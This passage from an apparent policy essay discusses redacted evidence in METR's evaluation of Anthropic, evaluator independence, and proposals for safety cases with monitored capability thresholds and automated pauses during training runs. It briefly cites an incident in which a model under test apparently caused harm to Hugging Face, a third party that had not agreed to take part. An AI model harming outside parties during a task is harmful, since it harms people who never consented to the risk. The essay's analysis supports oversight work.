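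They cannot fully check METR's conclusions either, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Assurance depends on evidence that others can examine, and METR's researchers were the only outsiders who could examine this evidence. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defends the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepts that they make METR's work harder to check, but argues that the details are commercially sensitive and could help other companies accelerate too.

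His argument is reasonable when applied to publication, but it does not justify showing the evidence to only one evaluator. Several organisations could examine it in confidence and report separately whether they agree. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans something similar, embedding evaluators from several organisations and giving them access comparable to that of its own employees.

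Evaluators also need independence. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, but it relies on the companies for access and the use of their models. A company that disliked METR's findings could decline to invite it back. A legal right of access would remove that pressure, and a company's public promise of access might too, if breaking it were embarrassing enough.

### Safety cases for training runs

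In September 2026, OpenAI proposed safety cases for training runs. Developers more often think of a safety case as something to complete before release, when the system already exists. A model changes during training, so its developers would have to argue that the run is safe when they can only predict the model's abilities. The Hugging Face incident shows why waiting until release might be too late, since the harm occurred while OpenAI was still testing.

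A useful safety case for a training run would have to commit people to specific actions. Suppose the developers predict that a model will solve at most 40% of a set of hacking problems by the end of the run, and design its isolation and monitoring for that level. If it solves 55% halfway through, their argument no longer holds, even if nothing has gone wrong. The safety case should state who then pauses the run and what new evidence that person needs before resuming it. Software could run the tests and enforce the pause.

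Deciding who should approve the run is harder. The developers understand the model best, but they lose money and time if the run does not go ahead. In July, some of the risk fell on Hugging Face, which had not agreed to take part in the evaluation. That gives outsiders a reasonable claim to have an evaluator or regulator examine the safety case before a similar run begins.
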